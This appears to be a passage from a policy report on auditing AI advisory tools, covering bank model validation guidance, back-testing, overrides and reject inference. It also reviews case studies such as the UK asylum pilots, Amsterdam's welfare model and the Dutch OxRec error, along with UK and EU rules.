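Validation starts from the model inventory, a list of every model that the bank uses, is building or has recently retired. The entry for the lending tool would give its purpose, inputs, actual use, any restrictions, and the dates of past and planned validations. An organisation needs such a list because it can't audit advice that it doesn't know its staff are receiving.

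The validator then assesses conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the intended purpose. One check is sensitivity analysis. If a 1% change in an applicant's reported revenue moves the estimated risk from 10% to 25%, the model is probably unstable. The validator also checks whether the training data represent the people who apply, since the lender's data leave out everyone it refused.

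Outcomes analysis compares the model's output to what happened. Back-testing is the form of outcomes analysis that uses a period from which the developers took no data, and waits as long as the forecast requires, which here is two years. The lender could back-test the tool on the 680 loans that its advised officers made in the trial:

| Forecast chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Range consistent with chance | Actual defaults |
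|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 9 | 3 to 15 | 8 |
| 8% | 300 | 24 | 15 to 33 | 26 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 9 to 23 | 20 |
| **All** | **680** | **49** | **36 to 62** | **54** |

Every figure falls within its range, so the tool passes. For long-term forecasts, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance also called for early-warning measures soon after launch, to supplement back-testing, not replace it. Three-month arrears would be one such measure, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

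After launch, ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. It includes benchmarking, which compares the model's output with another model or data source, such as a credit bureau's score. A difference doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since the benchmark may be wrong instead. The regulators also warned in 2011 against being too reassured by a close match.

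The guidance relies throughout on effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. In the 2011 version, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and the conditions in the 2026 version are much the same. Influence is the easiest of the three to neglect. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, the judge could decline to correct an error that reviewers had found. The 2011 guidance suggested testing influence by checking whether the bank has changed its models, or how it uses them, because of what validators found.

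Internal auditors come last and check that the inventory is complete, validations happen on time, and validators are independent and competent. In the 2011 version, auditors who had done some of the validation could not also assess the whole framework.

### Where the tests stop

The back-test compares forecasts with defaults, so it does not measure whether officers make better decisions with the forecasts than without them. The lender could produce a similar table from its holdout, where the software stored a forecast for each application but no officer saw it, and the tool might pass there too. The tool could therefore pass whether officers use the forecasts well, misuse them or never open the panel.

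A back-test can count against useful advice. Suppose officers respond to a forecast of 20% by asking for a guarantor, and only eight of those 80 borrowers default, which is below the expected range. If the bank then recalibrates the model to forecast 10%, officers may stop asking for guarantors. A health service runs the same risk if it retrains its pre-eclampsia score on treated women.

The guidance allows a bank to go further. The Federal Reserve describes outcomes analysis as assessing performance "relative to model objectives and business use", and expects development to begin with a clear statement of purpose. If the lender states that the tool's purpose is to estimate the chance of default, the back-test is enough. But if the stated purpose is to help officers approve more good borrowers and fewer bad ones, a validator who takes that purpose seriously has to test whether officers do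 so when they use the tool. The validator could also benchmark the tool against officers working without it. Regulators' examples of benchmarks are other models and outside data, but this comparison would be more informative for a tool meant to advise officers.

### Overrides and expert judgment

Regulators' view of overrides has changed with each version of the guidance. The OCC (1997) treated them mainly as a failure of discipline and warned banks that excessive overrides could undermine the integrity of a credit scoring model.

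By 2011 the Federal Reserve was telling banks to record overrides of a model, evaluate the reasons for them and track how the overridden cases turned out. It took frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as signs that the model probably needed revision. In consumer lending, the FDIC (2024) similarly told its examiners that managers should review reports on the performance of overrides.

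The 2026 guidance does not mention overrides. It keeps a sentence about using outcomes to evaluate expert judgment, but this refers to judgment that developers build into a model, not the judgment of a loan officer who reads its output. It also encourages feedback from users, which is useful but does not establish whether the users were right.

This is a real loss, although the 2011 approach also had gaps. It used helpful overrides as evidence about the model, but included no guidance on what to do when overrides made decisions worse. Revising the model won't fix that problem if the officers are at fault. More seriously, someone who follows wrong advice leaves no override to analyse. In the table at the beginning of the report, the tool was wrong on 20 applications and the officers followed it on 16. Of those 20, a review of overrides would examine only the other four. It also couldn't score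 any override that ended in a refusal.

The 2011 guidance also warned that staff are less likely to challenge a model's result when it benefits them. An officer whose bonus depends on loan volume has a reason to question refusals and accept approvals. According to the lender's log, officers overrode 40 of the tool's 300 recommendations to refuse (13%) and 60 of its 700 recommendations to approve (9%). Their bonuses may explain the difference, or the tool may make more mistakes when it recommends refusal. The difference is small, but an auditor should ask about it.

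### Champion-challenger tests

Lenders often test a new model, called the challenger, against the one they already use, called the champion. In the silent version of the test, both models score every application but officers see only the champion's advice. This resembles what the Federal Reserve called parallel outcomes analysis in 2011, in which a bank compares the forecasts of an original and an adjusted model against the same outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better, it isn't ready to replace the original.

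The silent version subtly favours the champion. If the champion's advice has led officers to refuse most restaurants, the lender has few restaurant loans on which to test the challenger, which may be much better at judging them.

In the live version, the lender sends a random share of applications to the challenger, and officers see its advice on those. This measures how decisions change when one kind of advice replaces another. It is close to what an audit needs, but the test includes no officers working without advice. The officers described earlier made 68% of decisions correctly after a year with the tool, while officers who had never had it made 70% correctly. If a challenger raised the 68% to 69%, the lender would install it and record an improvement, but would still be making worse decisions than it would have made with no tool.

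The remedy is to add a third arm, a holdout in which loan officers get no advice. A bank that runs live champion-challenger tests could do this with little extra work, because it already has the software to assign cases at random, store both models' output and follow the loans to the end. The holdout would still need to be as large as any other, and it would have the same problem with officers whose habits the tool has already changed.

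### Reject inference

A credit model trained only on approved applicants may predict poorly for those who were refused. Lenders can use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, and so include them when building or testing a model. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* notes that this requires assumptions about people who never got credit, and that wrong assumptions make the model worse.

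One common method estimates the default rate of refused applicants by taking the rate among approved applicants with the same score and multiplying it by some factor. Suppose the tool forecasts a 12% chance of default for each of 100 applicants whom the officers refused. If a default costs five times as much as a lost good customer, lending is worthwhile when the chance of default is below one in six, or 16.7%.

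| Assumed default rate, compared with approved applicants | Would have defaulted | Were the officers right to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 of 100 | No |
| 1.5 times as high | 18 of 100 | Yes |
| Twice as high | 24 of 100 | Yes |

The officers were right if the factor is above about 1.4 and wrong if it is below. But the factor represents how much the officers knew beyond the information the tool had. A factor of 1 assumes they knew nothing extra, and a factor of 2 assumes they knew a great deal. An auditor who uses reject inference to judge overrides therefore assumes the answer by choosing a factor. The method can still be reasonable for building a model, because the lender can check later whether the new version works better. In an audit, the honest approach is to report the threshold of about 1.4 and let people who know the officers' work debate whether the true factor is higher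 or lower.

### Approving some would-be refusals

The lender can replace the assumption with evidence by lending to a few of the people it would normally refuse. According to BankersOnline, some high-volume lenders briefly tried approving every applicant, giving low limits to those they would have turned down.

Choosing a random sample usually costs less, and starting with cases where the officers and the tool disagree costs even less. In the lender's log, 60 of every 1,000 applicants were refused by officers but would have been approved by the tool. That is 1,200 a year if the lender receives 20,000 applications. Suppose the lender approves a random 200 of these 1,200. A repaid loan earns $800 and a default costs $4,000.

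| | If 10% default | If 30% default |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 200 | 20 | 60 |
| Result of the test | $64,000 profit | $128,000 loss |
| Result of lending to all 1,200 each year | $384,000 profit | $768,000 loss |

In the first case, the tool was right about these applicants, so the test pays for itself and the lender gains a profitable group of customers. In the second case, the officers were right, and the lender has paid $128,000 to confirm that their refusals save it $768,000 a year. Two hundred loans are enough to tell the cases apart, because the margin of error is about four percentage points at a 10% default rate and six at 30%, and the break-even default rate of 16.7% lies outside both ranges.

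The same test costs more and achieves less among the 260 applicants per 1,000 whom both the tool and the officers would refuse. If 40% of them would default, 200 loans would lose about $224,000 and probably confirm that these applicants should be refused. The lender still needs a few of these loans, because without them it would never discover a group that both the tool and the officers misjudge. It could approve one in 50, or about 104 loans a year, costing about $116,000, and count each loan 50 times when it retrains the tool. Estimates that rely on such heavy weights are noisy, so this approach would mainly catch large mistakes.

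Low limits reduce the cost of test loans, but they may also give the lender the wrong default rate, because a borrower who can repay $2,000 may be unable to repay the normal $10,000. Borrowers who default may also end up with debts and a damaged credit record because a lender wanted data. That is a good reason to exclude applicants who plainly can't afford the loan, although the lender then learns nothing about them.

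These loans supply outcomes that the audit's logs lack. They would also narrow the estimate of how the tool would do on its own. In the holdout, the tool alone could have made between 50 fewer and 110 more errors than the officers per 1,000 applications, because nobody knew whether 80 refused applicants would have repaid. If a random sample of those 80 showed a 10% default rate, the best estimate would be 34 fewer errors. But the test loans can't show what officers would have decided without the advice, so the audit still needs a holdout.

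### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 guidance is not binding, and the Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators may still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and for smaller banks only if their use of models is unusually extensive or complex. It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, so banks have to rely on their general risk management for those systems.

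The guidance would therefore cover the lender's tool if it were a scoring formula at a large bank, but not if it were a language model that reads the file and writes a recommendation, which the lender is now more likely to buy. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are still obliged to address the risks despite the exclusion. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use on these systems.

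The regulators said in April that they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, covering generative and agentic AI in particular. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. Supervision has moved faster than the guidance. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain its risks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions,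 documents and risk tiers for examiners.

The most detailed federal document is Bulletin 2026-54, which the OCC issued on November 4, 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces it as support for examiners. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a September executive order and uses it to mean what the law calls artificial intelligence, together with its future promise. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework creates no expectations for banks, which do not have to assess themselves against it.

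Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises two arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, someone watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Both arrangements describe what the person can do, but not how well they do it. The lender has a human in the loop on every application, and those reviewers caught four of the tool's 20 mistakes.

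The parts on monitoring and assurance also do not cover the quality of decisions. According to the law firm's summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The OCC groups testing, internal audit and independent challenge under assurance, which is meant to provide evidence that controls keep working. If the control is an officer's signature, an examiner can confirm that every file has one, but an audit of AI advice needs to establish whether the signature improved the loan.

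The framework might draw attention away from advisory tools. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system's risk by its potential consequences, how much agency people give it, and how much human oversight it has. It says, for example, that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. These criteria are reasonable, but a bank might put an advisory tool in a low tier and scrutinise it lightly because an officer makes the final decision, even though nobody has measured whether the officer provides any protection. Oversight should lower a tool's risk rating only if the bank has tested that oversight, for instance with planted errors.

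Other countries set different boundaries, and CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that writes recommendations. It also calls for independent review of the adjustments banks make to model outputs. Canada's guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and expressly includes AI, so a Canadian bank could not exclude a chatbot as easily as the US guidance allows. Both documents still concentrate on the model and its controls, so a bank could comply with either without ever comparing decisions made with advice to decisions made without it.

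### Should other sectors copy banks?

Other organisations have good reason to copy much of bank model validation. A bank's inventory lists its models and names a person responsible for each, which many hospitals and employers would struggle to do for the AI tools their staff use. Validation by people with no stake in the result would also be better than letting the supplier test its own product or the manager who bought it report on its success. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to validate their own use of bought-in models and analyse performance on their own outcomes. Hospitals would benefit from doing the same, since a sepsis tool that works at one site may give doctors no useful warning at another. Regulators are also consulting on guidance about outside suppliers, and the consultation was still open in mid-November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed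 third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

Banks also keep checking their models after launch. A bank with a good monitoring programme would notice within months if its customers had changed, or if staff were applying a model to a product it was not built for. By contrast, New York City's bias audits of hiring tools take place about once a year and need not cover how recruiters use the tools.

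The objection to model validation is that it produces documents that people mistake for evidence. The American Banker article argues that many banks' AI committees and lists of approved tools now appear to address a risk that they have not addressed. It compares them to Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal auditors, which it says were not set up to challenge anyone. These are analogies, not data, and both companies failed through fraud, which no validation process was likely to stop. Still, the guidance offers no evidence that banks with better validation make better lending decisions, and validation has never produced much evidence of how well it works.

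Bank model validation can also become more burdensome than intended. The 2011 text was formally only guidance, but according to the article, the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was in effect a rule. The text called for a review of each model at least once a year. The OCC later had to clarify that community banks did not need to validate their models annually, which suggests that some small banks thought they did. A clinic with three AI tools and no statistician would gain little from copying a large bank's paperwork.

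The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the useful parts of bank validation need fairly few resources. An organisation of any size can keep a list of its tools, give someone independent the authority to stop one, and look at results after launch. But banks have not supplied a measurement of whether a tool's advice improves decisions, and other sectors that adopted their approach would inherit that gap. A simple way to expose it is to add a field to the list, which most organisations would have to leave blank at first, for the date and result of the last comparison between decisions made with and without the tool's advice.

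## Surveys, pilots and official audits

Most organisations that would leave that field blank do know how many staff use the tool, how much time staff think it saves, whether staff like it and, often, what a pilot concluded. The invented lender could have good figures for all of these and still be making worse loans.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it falls short on decision quality |
|---|---|---|
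| Usage counts | Who opens the tool, and how often | Following wrong advice counts the same as following right advice |
| Time saved | Whether staff could handle more cases | Staff may save time by checking less |
| User satisfaction | Whether staff want to keep the tool, and what frustrates them | Staff rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong |
| Pilot report | Whether the tool works in practice | It helps only if someone scored the decisions in both groups |

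If officers open the advice on 10% of files, it can directly change at most 10% of decisions, so an auditor should check usage counts before planning a trial.

### What people believe about their own work

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they had to guess how long their work would have taken without it. Some of their other answers are more informative because they concern things the scientists could observe. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The authors conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. A lender whose officers read files faster might also find that its bottleneck moves to a later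 stage.

People can badly misjudge how AI affects the time their work takes, even straight after doing it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

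The slowdown result is out of date, since the tools date from early 2025. METR's February 2026 follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that developers who had taken part in both studies now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because some developers had declined to take part, or had held back certain tasks, rather than work without AI. An organisation that waits too long to set up a holdout may find that its staff also refuse to work without AI.

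There is still reason to distrust self-reports even when the tools improve. The developers misjudged something they could have timed, and a loan officer who says that the advice improves their decisions is judging something much harder to see.

### The Home Office's asylum pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that the UK interior ministry piloted between May and December 2024. One uses a large language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises official information about applicants' home countries. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, but a summary that leaves out an episode of torture could still change a decision.

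Staff in the test and comparison groups logged their own cases. Those with the summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, and those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The department chose the participating units because they were available, and did not report assigning staff to the groups at random.

The evaluation did include a limited check of the decisions themselves. Reviewers checked a sample from each group using the department's ordinary quality assurance system and upheld a similar proportion in both. The department published neither the proportions nor the number of decisions checked. If reviewers normally uphold 80% of decisions, then even checking every logged case in the summary pilot (334 with the tool and 95 without) would have left a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the difference between the groups. With only a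 sample, the margin would have been wider. The executive summary states that the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but the conclusion omits that caution for the summary tool.

The pilot also removed the errors an auditor would most want to study. Technical specialists read every summary before staff saw it and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore measured how people work with summaries that a specialist had approved. If the department rolled out the tool without that check, roughly one summary in 11 would be faulty, and nobody knows how many staff would catch. If the model tends to fail on long or confused interviews, withdrawing those cases also left the test group with easier ones, which would exaggerate the time saved.

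The department interviewed 11 staff to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence against over-reliance, especially as the summaries took effort to check because they did not show where in the transcript each point came from. Deliberately omitting a few points from summaries of closed cases would have been a much better test.

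The Home Office recommended a full, larger-scale evaluation after deployment. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government had assessed the merits of using AI on asylum applications. The minister's reply, published as the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), cited the pilots and the minutes saved. Legal challenges may lead to closer scrutiny. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, a legal opinion argues that applicants could challenge decisions in which staff used the tools, partly because both tools create new text for the decision-maker to consider.

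### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam measured more than the Home Office did, and it stopped using its model, Smart Check. The model scored welfare applications on 15 facts, such as assets and past benefits, and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. An investigator looked into each flagged case, and another employee made the final decision. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real problems among those it investigated.

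Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version. They show how much a finding of bias can depend on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
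|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The city openly chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and that choice is reasonable.

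The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they install a model. Caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. Data scientists then reweighted the training data, which removed most of the model's bias against migrants. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

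The live pilot in 2023 reversed these results. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The training data probably caused some of the excess flags. More than half of the past investigations in it had found something worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. A model trained on such data will flag too many people unless someone raises the threshold.

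The new bias is harder to interpret. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points, so chance could explain it. Chance would be a less likely explanation for the same 22% gap if wrongful flags were much more common.

Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether it had a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's own entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes employees checking labels the model had already assigned. If so, the employees had seen the model's advice before their reviews,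 which therefore can't show what they would have decided without it.

The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. Stopping was defensible, because the pilot had found no benefit to weigh against the risk. But the city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. If it had sent a random half of the pilot's applications to caseworkers, it could at least have learned whether the caseworkers were flagging too many people in the same months.

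### Audits of government algorithms

National auditors in the Netherlands have mostly examined whether agencies control their algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) checked nine algorithms, chosen for their high risks or large effect on citizens, against a list of basic requirements. Three met all the requirements. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur, and the identity data office could not verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

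The auditors recommended written agreements with suppliers, better access controls and regular bias checks, and the responsible minister promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings. These changes are worthwhile, but an algorithm could meet every requirement without anyone knowing whether it improves officials' decisions. For example, one of the nine algorithms helps award housing benefit by paying clear applications automatically and sending doubtful ones to an official, and the requirements don't test whether it helps officials judge the doubtful cases better.

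The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 current and past AI systems at 70 organisations, and found that the government did not know whether many of them worked as intended. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems.

A later inspection shows why it is still worth checking whether a tool works as intended. Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. For each person, they must fill in OxRec, a formula that estimates the chance of reoffending, which they use about 43,500 times a year. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since 2018. It also treated everyone as free of serious mental illness. Using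 simulations, the inspectors estimated that these and other faults put people in the wrong risk category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases, usually one that was too low.

Officers' final judgments matched the tool's category in 78% of cases. This rate is almost no guide to the harm, because in every 100 cases the tool showed the wrong category in about 21 and officers departed from it in 22. Officers might have corrected all 21 errors, or followed all 21 and overridden 22 correct results. The inspectors acknowledged that they could not tell whether officers would have judged differently without OxRec, and they did not investigate how much wrong scores affected the advice that reached the courts.

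There was reason to suspect that the score influenced officers' judgments. A training podcast told officers that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin, and the software showed the score immediately before asking for a final judgment. If it had also asked for a judgment before showing the score, the probation service would now have eight years of unadvised judgments to compare with the advised ones. The fault allows a rough substitute, because an auditor could recompute the correct category for past cases and check whether officers' judgments followed that category or the one on the screen. The comparison would have to allow for errors being concentrated among particular groups, such as drug users.

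The inspectorate asked for progress reports every six months. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the probation service has stopped using the tool for now. Officers will make some decisions without it, which gives the service a chance to measure what the tool contributes.

### What the UK government asks evaluators to do

Official UK guidance comes close to recommending the comparison missing from these cases. The Evaluation Task Force published *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* in December 2024, just as the asylum pilots were ending. It is an annex to HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book*, the government's evaluation handbook, and remains in place after the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) announced a revised handbook in May.

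The Task Force tells evaluators to consider experiments first, and suggests randomising who gets the tool, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. Evaluators should also record how staff worked before the tool arrived, describe exactly what the comparison group does and name the AI model. Where an experiment is not feasible or appropriate, they may use other methods, including some that do not try to measure the size of an effect. A department can therefore follow the guidance without comparing decisions made with and without AI advice.

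The annex also includes a worked example that draws the wrong conclusion about whether a tool improved decisions. A fictional department gives a random half of its grant officers a tool that flags possible fraud. Officers without the tool reject 5% of applications, and officers with it reject 10%. Rejected applicants appeal, and win, at the same rate in both groups. The Evaluation Task Force concludes that officers with the tool did not reject more legitimate applications.

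That does not follow, because the rate is a share of rejections and the number of rejections has doubled. Suppose 4% of them end in a successful appeal:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Overturned on appeal | 40 | 80 |

The tool has doubled the number of known wrongful rejections. It may still be worth having, since it might also have stopped many improper grants, but the department would have to weigh those against the wrongful rejections. Many people with a good case never appeal. If only one in five does, the total number of wrongful rejections rises from 200 to 400. The department would learn more from a blind re-review of approved and rejected applications in each group.

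### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, is binding law, but it requires less evidence about decisions. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, consumer credit, public benefits, policing and asylum. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the systems according to the supplier's instructions, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months.

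These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems in the areas listed above. They mostly do not apply to older systems unless the design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, have until August 2, 2030 to bring existing systems into line, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gives that date for OxRec. The probation service had taken no steps to prepare because it did not consider the formula to be AI. The inspectors disagreed. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article in a Dutch law journal, uses OxRec to examine where statistics ends and AI begins.

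The Act does not require organisations to compare decisions made with AI advice to decisions made without it. An employer could train its recruiters about automation bias, give them authority to override the tool and record that it had done both, without measuring whether the recruiters catch the tool's mistakes. Training alone did not protect the Pakistani physicians described earlier from wrong advice.

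One exemption from the high-risk rules requires that a tool not materially influence decisions, which only such a comparison could establish. A tool in a listed area may qualify if, for example, it only does preparatory work, but not if it profiles people. A supplier might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises files. If the Act had applied in Britain, the asylum staff who felt uninfluenced by their summaries would have supported such a claim, but their impressions could not have shown that it was true.

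The duty to keep logs is more useful to an auditor, though the legal minimum of six months is too short for many decisions. A lender that kept its logs for only six months would delete its record of the advice long before it knew which loans had defaulted.
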